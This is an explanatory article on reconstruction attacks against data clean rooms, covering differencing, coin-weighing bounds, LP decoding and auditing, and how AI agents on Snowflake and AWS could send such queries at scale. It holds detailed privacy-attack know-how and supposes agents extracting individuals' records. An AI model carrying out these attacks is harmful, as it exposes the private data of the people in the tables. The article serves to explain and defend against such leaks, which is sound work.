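# Reconstruction of private records by AI agents that query data clean rooms

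## What a data clean room lets an agent see

A data clean room is a service that lets one organisation run restricted queries on another's data without seeing individual records. It returns only permitted outputs, usually counts, totals and averages. A large enough set of totals can determine the records behind them, much as enough equations determine their unknowns. In a reconstruction attack, someone uses such outputs to recover most of a hidden table. Until recently, human analysts sent the queries themselves or wrote scripts to send them. Now the queries can also come from an AI agent, which is a language model that plans, calls tools such as a database and acts on the results over many steps.

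Data clean rooms are cloud services that combine the data of different companies and export some result, according to *Data Clean Rooms: Separating Fact from Fiction* (2024), by staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. Despite the name, they are not rooms and do not clean data. A newspaper and a grocery store might use one to find out whether an advertisement worked, by identifying the grocery purchases of newspaper subscribers. Using a clean room differs from handing over a customer file because constraints limit which analyses each side may run and what may leave the service. Companies have to configure those constraints themselves, and the FTC staff warned that clean-room services often start from a default that gives both parties full access to all the data. Knowing that a company keeps data "in a clean room" is therefore not very informative without knowing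 which constraints the company switched on.

Much of the clean-room business is in advertising. Snowflake, a cloud data company, describes a consumer-goods manufacturer, a retailer and a publisher analysing their data together and using the result in their marketing. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also lists uses outside marketing. Financial institutions look for fraudulent transactions, and hospital networks and research institutions look for people who resemble the existing participants in a clinical trial. AdExchanger's *Why 2025 Marked The End Of The Data Clean Room Era* reported that marketers were dropping the term as the technology became a background part of the large cloud platforms. By then, travel, finance and credit-card companies had copied retailers in earning money from customer data, with clean rooms as part of the underlying technology.

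### The path of one query

If the newspaper and the grocery store use AWS's clean room service, one of them creates a "collaboration" and invites the other. They agree on who may run queries, who receives the results and who pays for the computing. Each then attaches rules to its own table as a data provider, the organisation whose records others will query.

An analyst at the newspaper now writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to count the subscribers in each region who bought the advertised product. The service checks the query against the rules on both tables. If the query passes, the service reads the tables where they are stored, matches customers through a shared key such as a pseudonymised identifier (a code that replaces a name or an email address), and computes the counts. It drops any region with too few people, writes the remaining rows to the agreed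 storage location and deletes its temporary copy of the data. The analyst gets a short table of regions and counts.

Under the service's SQL option, the parties can let the analyst write the queries and another member receive the answers. The analyst then cannot query adaptively, choosing each query after seeing earlier answers, unless the recipient passes those answers back.

Data providers use several protections, the simplest of which is to limit the form of the query. AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* describes a rule that allows queriers to ask only for counts, sums and averages. Providers can also approve individual query templates or, more permissively, allow every current and future query from a named AWS account.

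A minimum aggregation threshold withholds results computed from too few people. According to AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds*, the data provider sets the number. LiveRamp, a data-collaboration company, calls the threshold "crowd size". With a crowd size of 100, a row that describes fewer than 100 people does not appear in the result.

Noise is random error that the service adds to an answer, so the querier learns roughly how many people bought a product but not the exact number. Differential privacy is a mathematically defined way of choosing that noise to bound how much any one person's data can affect the outputs. Query limits cap how often or how much a querier can draw on the same data.

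### Two permitted totals and one salary

The threshold is the protection that people find most intuitive. It blocks any answer that describes fewer than, say, ten people. This prevents a single answer from exposing one person, but two answers combined can still do so.

AWS's documentation page *Considerations and limitations* gives an example of the failure. A querier asks for the sum of all salaries in the sales department and receives 1,000,000. The querier then asks for the same sum without Jane and receives 950,000, which reveals that Jane earns 50,000.

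Suppose the department has 20 employees and the service withholds any answer that covers fewer than 10 people. It would refuse a direct question about Jane's salary, but it would answer both sums, which cover 20 people with Jane and 19 without her. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives her salary. Raising the threshold to 20 would block the second sum, but the querier could then ask for the whole company's total with and without Jane. For any threshold well below the size of the table, some larger group will work.

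Computer scientists call this a differencing attack. The querier subtracts two permitted aggregates that differ by one person. This works only if the rules let the querier filter finely enough to leave out exactly one person, and the querier knows something that singles that person out. A cautious data provider will not allow filtering by name, but if Jane is the only member of the sales department in a certain postal code and age band, excluding that combination has the same effect as excluding her name. Such facts, which the querier already has from elsewhere, are called auxiliary information. AWS advises data providers to consider further restrictions, which it calls comparison controls, when a table has columns like department, postal code or age band, or when they do not fully trust the querier.

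On the same page, AWS advises data providers to assume that the querier and the other data providers are all trying to extract data about individuals, and that they are colluding. Collusion would undermine the separation between the member who writes queries and the member who reads answers, because they could share what they receive. To reduce the risk of attacks in bulk, AWS recommends budgets on data access and differential privacy. A per-query threshold cannot do this because it does not account for what the querier has already learned.

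### A list of hidden yes/no values

To count queries it is convenient to strip the data down. Number the people in the table from 1 to n, and let xᵢ be 1 if person i bought the advertised product and 0 if not. The hidden data is then a list of n ones and zeros. A counting query selects a group S of people and returns the number of ones in it:

a(S) = the sum of xᵢ over everyone in S.

With a threshold of N, the service answers only if S contains at least N people. With noise, the querier receives a(S) + e, where e is a random error. Salaries can be represented the same way, with amounts in place of ones and zeros. Counts and sums are both linear queries, which are weighted sums over the records.

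If j is Jane and S is a group that contains her, then her value is xⱼ = a(S) − a(S without j). A querier who wants the whole list can repeat this subtraction by asking for the total, then the total without person 1, without person 2, and so on. One total and n − 1 exclusions are enough, since the last person's value is the total minus everyone else's. With exact answers and free choice of groups, n queries therefore recover n hidden values, so a department of 20 takes 20 queries. A cleverer choice of groups can reduce that number.

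A querier can also recover individual records from groups that differ by more than one person. Suppose the threshold is two people and nobody buys more than one unit of a product. Persons 1 and 2 together bought one unit, persons 2 and 3 together bought one, and persons 1 and 3 together bought two. The querier can treat these answers as a system of equations and solve for all three records. The last answer means that persons 1 and 3 both bought the product, so, by either of the other answers, person 2 did not. Each group meets the threshold, and any two of the groups differ by two people, so a filter that looked only for near-identical pairs of queries would miss the attack.

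Attacks of this sort can end in quite different places, and discussions of clean rooms often run them together.

In Jane's case, the querier learns one hidden value about one chosen person, which is called an attribute inference attack. The attack can take as few as two queries, and it reveals nothing about the other 19 salaries except their sum. That limit doesn't help Jane, but it matters to a data provider working out how much could leak in total, because losing the whole table would expose much more.

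A reconstruction attack recovers most of the list, where "most" has to be judged against guessing. If only 5 percent of customers bought the product, a querier who writes down "no" for everybody is right 95 percent of the time without sending a query. An attack with 95 percent accuracy may therefore have achieved nothing on that table, though on an evenly split table it would have recovered nearly all of the list.

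Re-identification ties a recovered record to a name. A real table has many columns, and an attacker might work out from aggregate answers that it contains a woman in her forties, in a certain postal code, who bought nicotine patches. The attacker has recovered her record correctly but cannot yet name her. To do that, the attacker needs a second source, such as a customer file or a public register, in which the same combination of facts appears next to a name and belongs to only one person. The list model leaves out this step if we assume that the querier knows who "person 17" is. If the numbers are pseudonymous codes, the attacker still has to link them to names, and may fail. An attacker who has reconstructed a large share of a table may therefore be able to name few of the people in it. The step is unnecessary when the attacker starts from a name, as with Jane.

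### How agents reach clean rooms

In 2026 Snowflake gave AI agents two ways into its clean rooms. In its release note of 26 March 2026, Snowflake announced that its coding agent, Cortex Code, could now create, review and join clean rooms, register data and query templates, and run analyses. The second way gives people who do not write code natural-language access to clean rooms. This feature was in private preview, a trial stage, when Snowflake first presented it. Snowflake has since moved it to public preview under the name DCR Agent, according to its release note of 26 May 2026. Snowflake's *All release notes* lists four clean-room updates between late October and 20 November 2026, none of which announces a general release of the agent.

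The DCR Agent is a narrow tool. According to Snowflake's documentation, it runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and can join a collaboration, describe its contents and run two approved templates. One template counts the records that two datasets share. The other lists those records with their attributes and exports the list to an approved account. The second template releases records by agreement, so its output leaves nothing to reconstruct. Users need separate permissions for the agent and the collaboration, and administrators can see the results of every analysis that users run through the agent.

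Cortex Code can do more. Since May it can also request new templates, which go through an approval process, so the other parties keep a say over what it may ask. According to Snowflake's release log, unattended scheduled runs of the coding agent became generally available in November, though the entry contains no mention of clean rooms. The company maintains that all interactions through either agent stay within approved templates, policies and controls. That claim concerns which queries an agent can send, but permitted queries can be enough to reconstruct a private record, as the example of Jane shows.

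AWS has taken a more general approach by publishing "skills" for AI coding assistants. AWS's *Skills* defines these as packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when a task needs them. Some concern Clean Rooms. The copy of the Clean Rooms skill in the Tessl registry, *aws-cleanrooms*, covers permission errors and missing logs but not how to write or run analyses.

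Agents can get broader access through the server that lets them operate AWS as a whole. AWS advertises access to more than 300 services and 15,000 operations, and an isolated environment where an agent can write and run Python scripts. An agent with the right permissions could plausibly send a clean-room query, collect the answer and do arithmetic on it without using other tools. Administrators can give agents narrower permissions than the people they work for, and the service logs every request.

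### What an agent changes in principle

The subtraction that exposed Jane is easy to do once. Repeating it for 10,000 customers requires thousands of slightly different queries, a record of which groups each one covered, and a large system of equations to solve. Few analysts would do this by hand. An agent can continue until its permissions or money run out, and it can send a new query within seconds of reading the last answer.

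Ordinary scripts could run quickly and continuously long before language models existed. But before a script can carry out the attack, someone must know that such attacks exist, study the clean room's rules, write SQL that satisfies them, and revise it when the service refuses a query. An agent competent at SQL and at solving equations could do these steps too, which would let someone with little training start the attack. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably current agents can do this.

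An agent mainly saves the analyst's time, but the computing still costs money. AWS charges by the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds. If that minimum applies to each query separately, 1,000 short queries are billed as at least 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, whether an agent or an analyst writes them.

An agent has to work within the same rules as a person. A cap on queries stops it after the same number, though it gets there sooner, and noise makes its answers just as imprecise. The permitted query forms probably matter most. An agent limited to two fixed templates has little choice of groups, however good its SQL, while one whose account can run any query can pick almost any group that the threshold allows.

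## How many aggregate answers determine the hidden records

A querier who leaves out one person at a time needs n exact counts to recover n hidden values, but can use fewer by choosing the groups more cleverly. If the answers are noisy, the querier needs more counts but can often still recover most of the list. Mathematicians worked out the exact case in the 1960s as a puzzle about counterfeit coins. The theory of the noisy case dates from 2003 and led directly to differential privacy.

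### Four people, three counts

Take four people with hidden values x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and ask for three exact counts:

a = x₁ + x₂ + x₄

b = x₁ + x₃ + x₄

c = x₂ + x₃ + x₄

Three equations do not normally determine four unknowns. These do, because every unknown is 0 or 1. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two of the groups and person 4 appears in all three, so adding the answers gives

a + b + c = 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 3x₄.

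The first term on the right is even, so the sum is odd if x₄ is 1 and even if x₄ is 0. This reveals person 4's value. Subtracting x₄ from each answer leaves the three pair totals x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. Half of their sum is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and subtracting each pair total from this gives the three remaining values.

Suppose the answers are 2, 2 and 1. They add up to 5, so person 4 bought the product. The pair totals are then 1, 1 and 0, so person 1 bought it and persons 2 and 3 did not.

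This example, apart from the numbering, comes from Erdős and Rényi's *On Two Problems of Information Theory* (1963). They listed every case and showed that only 16 of the 64 conceivable triples of answers can occur, one for each possible table. They also noted that two counts are never enough to determine the records of four people.

As in the earlier three-person example, neither a minimum group size nor a filter for near-identical queries would block these counts. On a larger table, the querier can work in blocks of four, so a department of 20 takes 15 yes/no counts. A higher minimum would block such small groups, but the querier can add the same large set of outsiders to every group, ask for the outsiders' total once, and subtract it from each count.

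### Weighing coins

In Erdős and Rényi's puzzle, some of n coins are false and lighter than the rest. A scale shows the total weight of any group of coins. Since the weights of a real coin and a false coin are known, the total reveals how many coins in the group are false, so each weighing is a counting query.

There is a simple limit on how few counts can work. A list of n zeros and ones can take 2ⁿ forms. One count has at most n + 1 possible values, so k counts have at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible sequences of answers. If that number is smaller than 2ⁿ, two different tables must produce the same answers, and no amount of computing can tell them apart. The querier therefore needs at least

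n / log₂(n + 1)

counts. For 10,000 people that is about 753. The limit applies to adaptive queriers too, as Bshouty (2009), in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, points out.

A querier who fixes all the groups in advance needs about twice as many answers, 2n/log₂ n, or roughly 1,500 for 10,000 people. This is because, for most tables, the count in a large group falls within a modest multiple of √n of half the group's size. A count therefore distinguishes only about √n possibilities rather than n, which gives half the information assumed in the simple limit.

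About 2n/log₂ n counts are also enough. Erdős and Rényi showed that randomly chosen groups can identify every possible table with about 3.17n/log₂ n counts. Random groups need only about 2n/log₂ n if the querier accepts a small chance of failure on a randomly chosen table. Lindström, and independently Cantor and Mills, constructed explicit groups that identify every table with about 2n/log₂ n counts. According to Bshouty, a computer can construct these groups and solve for the hidden list in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of n. All of these formulas describe large n, so the figures for 10,000 people are approximate.

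When few people have a 1, the querier needs even fewer counts. Suppose the querier knows that exactly 100 of the 10,000 people bought the product. A result of Grebinski and Kucherov, which Bshouty cites, implies that a fixed set of roughly 400 counts is enough to identify the buyers. Their proof shows only that such a set exists, and Bshouty knew of no fast way to identify the buyers from the answers.

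These schemes depend on exact answers. In the four-person example, an error of one in a single count turns an odd sum into an even one and gives the wrong value for person 4.

### Noisy answers to every possible question

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a service that adds an error to every count and asked how large the errors must be to stop a querier from recovering nearly the whole list.

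One simple attack assumes no limit on the querier's questions or computing time. Suppose the data covers 100 people and each count the service returns is off by at most 5. The querier asks for the count in each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, then searches for a list of 100 zeros and ones whose count for every group is within 5 of the service's answer. The true list meets this condition, so at least one such list exists, and the querier accepts the first one it finds.

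That list is wrong about at most 20 people. Suppose it were wrong about 21 or more. Some of them bought the product but have a 0 in the list, and the others have a 1 but did not buy it. One of these two sets, call it S, must contain at least 11 people. The true count for S and the list's count for S then differ by at least 11, since one is zero and the other is the size of S. But both counts must be within 5 of the service's answer for S, so they can differ by at most 10. The list therefore would not have fit the answer for S. The querier does not need to know which group S is, because it has asked about every group.

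The same argument works for a table of any size. If the table covers n people and each answer is off by at most αn, the recovered list is wrong about at most 4αn people. Answers that are off by at most 5 percent of n therefore leave at least 80 percent of the values correct. That is better than guessing if the table is evenly split, but not if very few people bought the product.

Making 2¹⁰⁰ queries, a 31-digit number, is impractical, but at that level of noise the querier cannot manage with many fewer. Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain why using the example of a service that secretly discards a random half of a table of n records, answers from the remaining half and doubles the result. Its answers to k queries are off by at most about √(n log k), so it can answer exponentially many queries with errors below 5 percent, but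 nobody can recover the values it discarded. If the hidden values are evenly split, the querier can at best learn the kept half and correctly guess half of the rest, or about 75 percent in total.

Such a service would still protect people poorly, because it can reveal everything about the people whose records it kept. Preventing reconstruction is a much weaker goal than protecting each person.

### Random groups and a linear program

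The attack becomes practical when the errors are smaller. Dinur and Nissim's efficient version uses random groups, with a coin toss deciding whether each person is included. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) reports that, for a list of n people, the attack takes about n(log n)² groups and recovers all but a vanishing share of the list, as long as the errors are well below √n.

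The √n comes from how much a wrong list's count differs from the true count on a random group. Suppose there are 10,000 people, the errors are at most 5, and one list is wrong about 1,000 people. Only those 1,000 people can make the list's count differ from the true count. A random group includes about half of them, and each one included raises or lowers the difference by one. These changes partly cancel, leaving a difference with a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or about 16.

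The wrong list fits the answer to a query only if the difference is at most 10, which happens about half the time (less often if its mistakes run mostly in one direction). The chance that it fits all the answers after 20,000 random queries is around 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Since there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, every list with 1,000 or more mistakes almost certainly contradicts at least one answer, so any list that still fits is almost certainly at least 90 percent correct.

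This would no longer work if the errors could reach 100 (√n here). On an evenly split table, even a list that is wrong about all 10,000 people typically gives a count only about 50 away from the true one for a random group, so the errors would hide the difference.

Checking 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ lists one at a time is out of the question, so Dinur and Nissim let the computer consider fractions. The querier replaces each hidden value with an unknown yᵢ that may be any number from 0 to 1. Each answer a(S), with errors of at most E, then gives two inequalities:

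a(S) − E ≤ the sum of yᵢ over everyone in S ≤ a(S) + E.

Finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. A solution exists because the true list satisfies all the inequalities. The querier takes any solution and rounds each yᵢ to 0 or 1.

Rounding gives the wrong value for a person only if yᵢ was at least one half away from the true value. So a solution that rounds to the wrong value for many people is far from the true list, and random groups rule it out as before. The proof is harder because there are infinitely many fractional lists to rule out. It can cover them with a fine but finite grid, show that every grid point far from the true list is ruled out, and then show that the points in between give nearly the same answers as the grid points near them.

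Cohen and his co-authors state that if the answers have errors of at most E, the attack gets at most a constant times E² people wrong. This bound does not depend on the size of the table, so errors that spoil the attack on a table of 1,000 people may barely affect it on a table of a million.

*Reconstruction Attacks* (Ullman, 2017) gives a bound that connects this attack with the exhaustive one. A querier with k random queries and unlimited computing power can tolerate errors up to somewhat less than √(n ln(k/n)). This is close to √n when k is a moderate multiple of n, and close to n when k approaches 2ⁿ. In between, extra queries raise the tolerable error very little. Under this formula, tolerating three times as much noise requires raising the number of queries per person to its ninth power, for example from 10 to a billion.

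### When some answers are wildly wrong

The linear program above requires a limit E that holds for every answer, and one answer far outside that limit can leave the program with no solution. The service might therefore try to protect the records by answering most queries accurately and a few with nonsense.

Dwork and colleagues showed that the defence fails. Their querier asks a number of queries proportional to n, then looks for the list that minimises the sum of the absolute differences between the service's answers and the answers the list would give. This method is called LP decoding, after linear programming. The querier sets up the linear program by adding one unknown tᵢ per answer, requiring tᵢ to be at least as large as the difference in either direction, and minimising the sum of the tᵢ.

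Minimizing the total distance makes the method resistant to outliers, for the same reason that a median resists them better than an average. If five readings of one number are 7, 7, 7, 1,000 and −50, the value with the smallest total distance to them is 7.

Dwork and her co-authors found exactly how many arbitrary answers the method can tolerate when each query is a weighted sum with normally distributed weights. Suppose the service answers some queries arbitrarily and the rest exactly. The true list then has misfit only on the corrupted answers. Replacing the true list with a wrong one changes the answers computed from the list. Each change on a clean answer adds its full size to the misfit, while a change on a corrupted answer can reduce the misfit by at most its size. So a wrong list can fit at least as well as the true one only if the changes on the corrupted answers total at least as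 much as the changes on the clean ones.

When the query weights are normally distributed, so are the changes in the answers when a wrong list replaces the true one. The largest 23.9 percent of these changes, by absolute size, make up half of the total. If fewer than 23.9 percent of the answers are corrupt, LP decoding therefore returns the true list, even if the service picks the worst possible answers to corrupt. Above that share, a service that knows the queries can make LP decoding return any list it likes. If the uncorrupted answers also have small errors, the number of people the attack gets wrong grows with the square of those errors.

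Few query systems would accept weights from a normal distribution. The analysis therefore also covers weights of +1 and −1, which give the number of buyers inside a group minus the number outside it. An agent can get this difference from two ordinary counts. The attack still works when up to 23.9 percent of the answers are wrong, but even if the rest are exact, it may get a fixed number of people wrong, however large the table.

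A service that adds random noise is easier to attack than one that tailors its errors to the queries. If the service selects which answers to corrupt independently of the queries, the attack works even when almost half of the answers are corrupted. If the large errors are also equally likely to be positive or negative, it works even when almost all of the answers have them. Independent, symmetric noise therefore prevents the attack only if nearly every answer has an error of order √n.

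The number of queries per person that the proof requires grows roughly as 2π/(0.239 − ρ)³, where ρ is the share of corrupted answers. When ρ is near 14 percent, that comes to thousands of queries per person. Decoding needs far fewer in practice. Dwork and her colleagues cite error-correction experiments in which LP decoding withstood almost 30 percent corruption with two equations per unknown, and 35 percent with four. They think these results beat their own limit because the experimenters did not choose the errors to do the most damage.

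With unlimited computing time, the querier needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. Half is not enough, because a service could answer half of the queries from the true table and the other half from a table with every 0 and 1 swapped, and no querier could then tell which table was real.

### One query per person

A querier can use exactly n queries, where n is the number of people in the table, without randomness. In *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, Dwork and Yekhanin (2008) assume that n is a power of two and label each person with a binary number. For each set of binary positions, the querier asks for the count among people whose labels have an even number of ones in those positions. The empty set selects the whole table, and every other set selects exactly half.

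The querier then doubles each half-table count and subtracts the total, which gives the number of buyers inside the group minus the number outside. To find one person's value, the querier adds the results for all groups that contain the person, including the total, subtracts the results for the groups that do not, and divides by n. Everyone else's values cancel out because any other person is on the same side as the target in exactly half of the groups. The errors in the n answers largely average out.

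For a table of 16,384 people and errors of at most 5, the argument shows that at most 900 recovered values are wrong, or 5.5 percent, even if the errors combine in the worst possible way. If the errors are instead independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise left in each person's recovered value has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so rounding almost always gives the correct value.

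No threshold below half the table blocks any of these queries, and any two of the half-table groups differ by half of the people.

The calculation is a Fourier transform that takes about n log n steps, whereas the paper gives a worst case of about n⁵(log n)⁴ for Dinur and Nissim's linear program. It also cannot fail by chance, since the groups are not random.

### One person at a time

The attacks on noisy answers described so far all reveal almost nothing until the querier has asked roughly n questions, and then they reveal nearly everything. A querier who wants only one person's data can use Dwork and Yekhanin's second attack, which needs a number of queries that does not depend on the size of the table.

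The attack uses weighted sums with whole-number weights from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, and does its arithmetic on remainders after division by p. The querier could learn person 1's value from a query with weight (p − 1)/2 on person 1 and zero on everyone else. The answer is either 0 or (p − 1)/2, and these are far enough apart to distinguish despite some noise. But the service might corrupt that answer.

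The querier therefore never sends that query. It draws a random curve through the query in the space of all possible queries and sends p − 1 other queries on the curve, each of which looks random by itself. The true answers along the curve follow a quadratic formula, so the querier searches for the quadratic that fits most of the answers it receives and computes its value at the unsent query.

The attack succeeds with probability at least 3/4 even when almost half of the answers are arbitrary, and repeating it makes failure rare. If a quarter of the answers are arbitrary and the rest are off by at most one, p = 331 satisfies the paper's conditions, so the attack uses 330 queries for one person in a table of any size.

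The errors in the other answers must be much smaller than the largest weight, a requirement Dwork and Yekhanin call the weakest aspect of the result. A service could defeat the attack on one person by secretly flipping that person's value and answering accurately from then on. The attack may also fail for a querier limited to plain counts, because building a weighted sum out of counts multiplies their errors, and errors of one in each count could add up to as much as the largest weight.

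### Statistics that do not look like sums

A data provider might release no counts by group, only the results of statistical models. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, showed that many such results contain linear equations in the hidden values.

Any function of a value that can only be 0 or 1 is linear. If g(0) and g(1) are its two possible results, then g(x) = g(0) + x·(g(1) − g(0)). A sum of such functions over all the people is therefore a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a known number.

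The error rate of a classifier is an example. Suppose a model uses age and postal code to predict who bought a product. It predicts "yes" for 40 of 100 people, and the provider reports 30 errors. These errors are the buyers among the 60 people predicted "no" and the non-buyers among the 40 predicted "yes". The querier knows everyone's age and postal code, so it can work out who is in each group. It can also calculate that the group of 40 contains 10 more buyers than the group of 60. The error rate therefore answers one query with weights of +1 for the 40 people and −1 for the 60, and a different classifier would provide another such query.

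Regression coefficients look less promising because a computer finds them by solving an optimisation problem. But at the best fit, the slope of the total error is zero. For standard linear and logistic regression, this means that for each known attribute, the sum over all people of

(hidden value − predicted value) × attribute

is zero. The querier can compute the predicted values from the published coefficients. What remains is one linear equation in the hidden values for each coefficient.

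Whether the equations determine the table depends on how many there are and how much they differ. The proofs cover a provider that releases the same statistic for every set of k known attributes, on data where the attributes vary randomly. For error rates and similar fractions, the number of attributes must be at least roughly the k-th root of the number of people, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 people and sets of two, that is about 100 attributes. For regression, the guarantee requires about as many attributes as people, which few customer tables have.

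To solve the equations, the querier can use LP decoding or ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared misfits. Least squares is faster but fails if a few answers are far off. Its accuracy depends particularly on the smallest singular value of the matrix of query weights, which measures how little the answers can move when the table changes by a given amount. If some change to the table hardly moves any of the answers, noise will hide it. The structured half-table groups are ideal in this respect because every change to the table moves their answers appreciably.

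Other sets of queries make reconstruction much harder. Cohen and colleagues note that a service can achieve differential privacy with errors far below √n for histograms, in which each person falls into exactly one bar, and for threshold queries (such as "how many people are younger than 40?", repeated for every age). A provider that allows only these kinds of queries can therefore protect the records with much less noise.

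### How long noise lasts

Dinur and Nissim also proved that noise of about √T is enough to preserve privacy if the querier can take at most T steps. Every query takes at least one step, so T also limits the number of queries.

The square root comes from the way evidence accumulates across noisy answers. Suppose the service adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each count. One person's value moves a count by at most 1, or 1/σ standard deviations. Over T answers, evidence about that person grows in proportion to √T, so the two possible values end up at most √T/σ standard deviations apart. If σ equals √T, the separation is at most one standard deviation, enough for a hint but not for much confidence. If σ is five times √T, the separation is at most one fifth of a standard deviation, which is nearly useless.

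For a table of n = 1,000,000 people and a cap of T = 2,500 queries, √T is 50. A typical count over half the table might be 250,000, so an error of 50 would not matter to an analyst. Without a cap, the service would need errors of around √n, or 1,000, to protect against a querier with enough time to run the efficient attacks.

How well noise protects the records depends on how many queries the service allows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50, 2,500 queries give only a weak hint about any one person. With the same noise, 131,072 queries on a table of 131,072 people let the structured attack recover about 96 percent of the values. The cap on queries has to count every answer released from the table, whoever receives it, because two colluding queriers with 2,500 queries each have 5,000 between them.

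### Naming people and keeping errors small

Every attack above lets the querier choose exactly who is in each group. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the querier does this without names, using attributes it already knows for everyone in the table. Any rule that includes or excludes people based on those attributes defines a group. For example, the querier can form random-looking groups by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input into an effectively random output, to the attributes.

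The querier can reconstruct individual records only if the attributes distinguish people from one another. Fourteen yes/no attributes have 16,384 combinations, enough in principle to give each of 10,000 people a different one, but real customers often share the same combination. If two people share every attribute that the querier can use, every group includes both or neither, so queries can reveal at most their combined total, however many are run.

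The querier does not always need to know the attributes beforehand. Dwork and colleagues describe a querier who recovers a hidden value for each row but can identify the row only by its hash values. If the querier later learns enough about someone to compute that person's hash values, the querier can look up that person's hidden value.

The attack also works only if the service accepts queries about such strange groups. Kasiviswanathan and his co-authors acknowledge that a sum over hashed attributes is unlikely to appear in an ordinary statistical publication, so they turned to statistics that people do publish. A system that accepts free-form queries is more exposed, as the attack on Diffix, a commercial query system, showed.

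The other assumption is that the errors stay well below √n. Relative to the size of the table, this limit gets stricter as the table grows. √n is 10 percent of the table for 100 people, 1 percent for 10,000, and 0.1 percent for a million. Rounding counts to the nearest ten adds an error of at most 5, so it does almost nothing to protect a large table.

None of these attacks on noisy answers requires the querier to choose questions based on earlier answers. Dwork and Yekhanin observed in 2008 that every attack in the literature was non-adaptive, meaning the querier asks all the questions first and does the computing afterwards. A fixed script could therefore send the queries, if the service accepts them all as written.

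## What an agent gains by choosing each query after the last answer

When the goal is to reconstruct a whole table from counts, an agent that reads each answer before writing the next query has little advantage over a script with a fixed list of queries, because a fixed list is enough. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, describe the random-group attack for lists with as few as 1.1 queries per person.

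Private information can leak even when the data provider chooses the list of queries. According to the survey by Dwork and colleagues, researchers showed in 2008 that published averages could reveal whether a particular person had taken part in a genetic study. They compared the person's DNA with the frequency of each genetic variant among the participants and in the general population. A participant's DNA tends to match the study's frequencies slightly better, and the difference becomes clear over enough variants. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research funder, then changed their access policy for such statistics.

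This weakens the separation in AWS's clean rooms between the member who writes queries and the member who reads answers. If the recipient hands over all the answers at the end, a fixed list of queries works just as well.

The coin-weighing results limit how much adaptivity can save when counts are exact. For 10,000 people, it can at best halve the number of counts, from roughly 1,500 to 753. In the four-person example, if the first count, x₁ + x₂ + x₄, is 0 or 3, it reveals all three people's values, and the querier needs only one more count instead of two. That happens for 4 of the 16 possible tables, so the average falls from 3 counts to 2.75.

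If the noise is independent, an agent hardly improves its accuracy by spending its remaining queries on the people it is still unsure about. Suppose it uses Dwork and Yekhanin's half-table groups and repeats them until it has sent k queries. Noise with standard deviation σ then leaves an error of about 2σ/√k in each person's recovered value, whether the groups are drawn from 10,000 people or only from the 100 it is unsure about. Asking about a single person k times would only halve the error, to σ/√k.

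### Finding a person and finding a query that works

Adaptivity is more useful to a querier who wants one person's data and doesn't yet know how to single that person out. Suppose the querier knows ten facts about Jane, but the service allows at most three conditions in a filter. There are 120 ways to choose three facts. A fixed script would have to request salary totals for all 120 combinations to be sure of including any that fits only Jane. An adaptive querier can count the employees who fit each combination until it finds one that fits only her, then request salary totals for that combination.

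An agent can also learn which queries the service accepts. Suppose there are five plausible ways to write each of 1,000 queries, and the service accepts only one of them, the same one each time. A script that tries every version sends 5,000 queries. An agent finds the accepted form within five attempts and can then work through a fixed list, sending at most 1,004 queries in total. It might not need to experiment on the target's data, since it could test the same rules on a table of its own.

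Controlling the queries helps an agent learn more even when it never adapts them to earlier answers. *Auditing Private Prediction* reports experiments on systems that release noisy predictions from a machine-learning model. Adversaries who could not control the queries learned significantly less than those with full control. Predictions differ from the counts that clean rooms release, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

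### What a refusal reveals

A service can use an auditor, which checks each new query against those already answered and refuses any that would expose someone. The obvious design computes the true answer, then refuses to release it if the querier could use it to deduce anyone's value.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim pointed out that such refusals can leak information. Suppose three people have the hidden values a, b and c. The querier asks for max(a, b, c) and learns that it is 9. It then asks for max(a, b).

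If the true answer is 9, the auditor can release it safely, because the querier can't tell whether a or b is 9, and c could be anything up to 9. If the true answer is 5, releasing it would show that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. But the querier knows how the auditor works, so it can infer from the refusal that max(a, b) is below 9 and therefore that c = 9, which is the value the auditor was trying to protect.

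Their remedy, simulatable auditing, decides on refusals without looking at the hidden data. The auditor uses only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. It checks every possible answer to the new query that is consistent with the earlier ones, and refuses if any of them would expose someone. Here max(a, b) could be 5 as far as the querier knows, so the auditor refuses whatever the true values are. The querier could have predicted that refusal, so it learns nothing from it.

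The drawback is that the auditor refuses harmless queries. If a is 9, the true answer wouldn't have exposed anyone, but the analyst still doesn't get it.

How much this costs depends on the type of query. For exact sums of salaries with no known upper or lower limit, it costs nothing. Whether a set of sums exposes someone depends only on which groups they cover, so the auditor can make the right decision from the group lists alone. (It can still answer at most n − 1 independent sums about n people.)

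For counts of yes/no values, the strict rule makes the service useless. The number of buyers in a group of 100 could be 0 or 100, and either answer would reveal everyone's value, so the auditor has to refuse the first query. A usable auditor must ignore such unlikely answers, which requires assumptions about how likely each table is.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different remedy for sum, maximum, minimum and other aggregate queries. The auditor works out what the querier can infer from each refusal and accounts for this when checking the next query.

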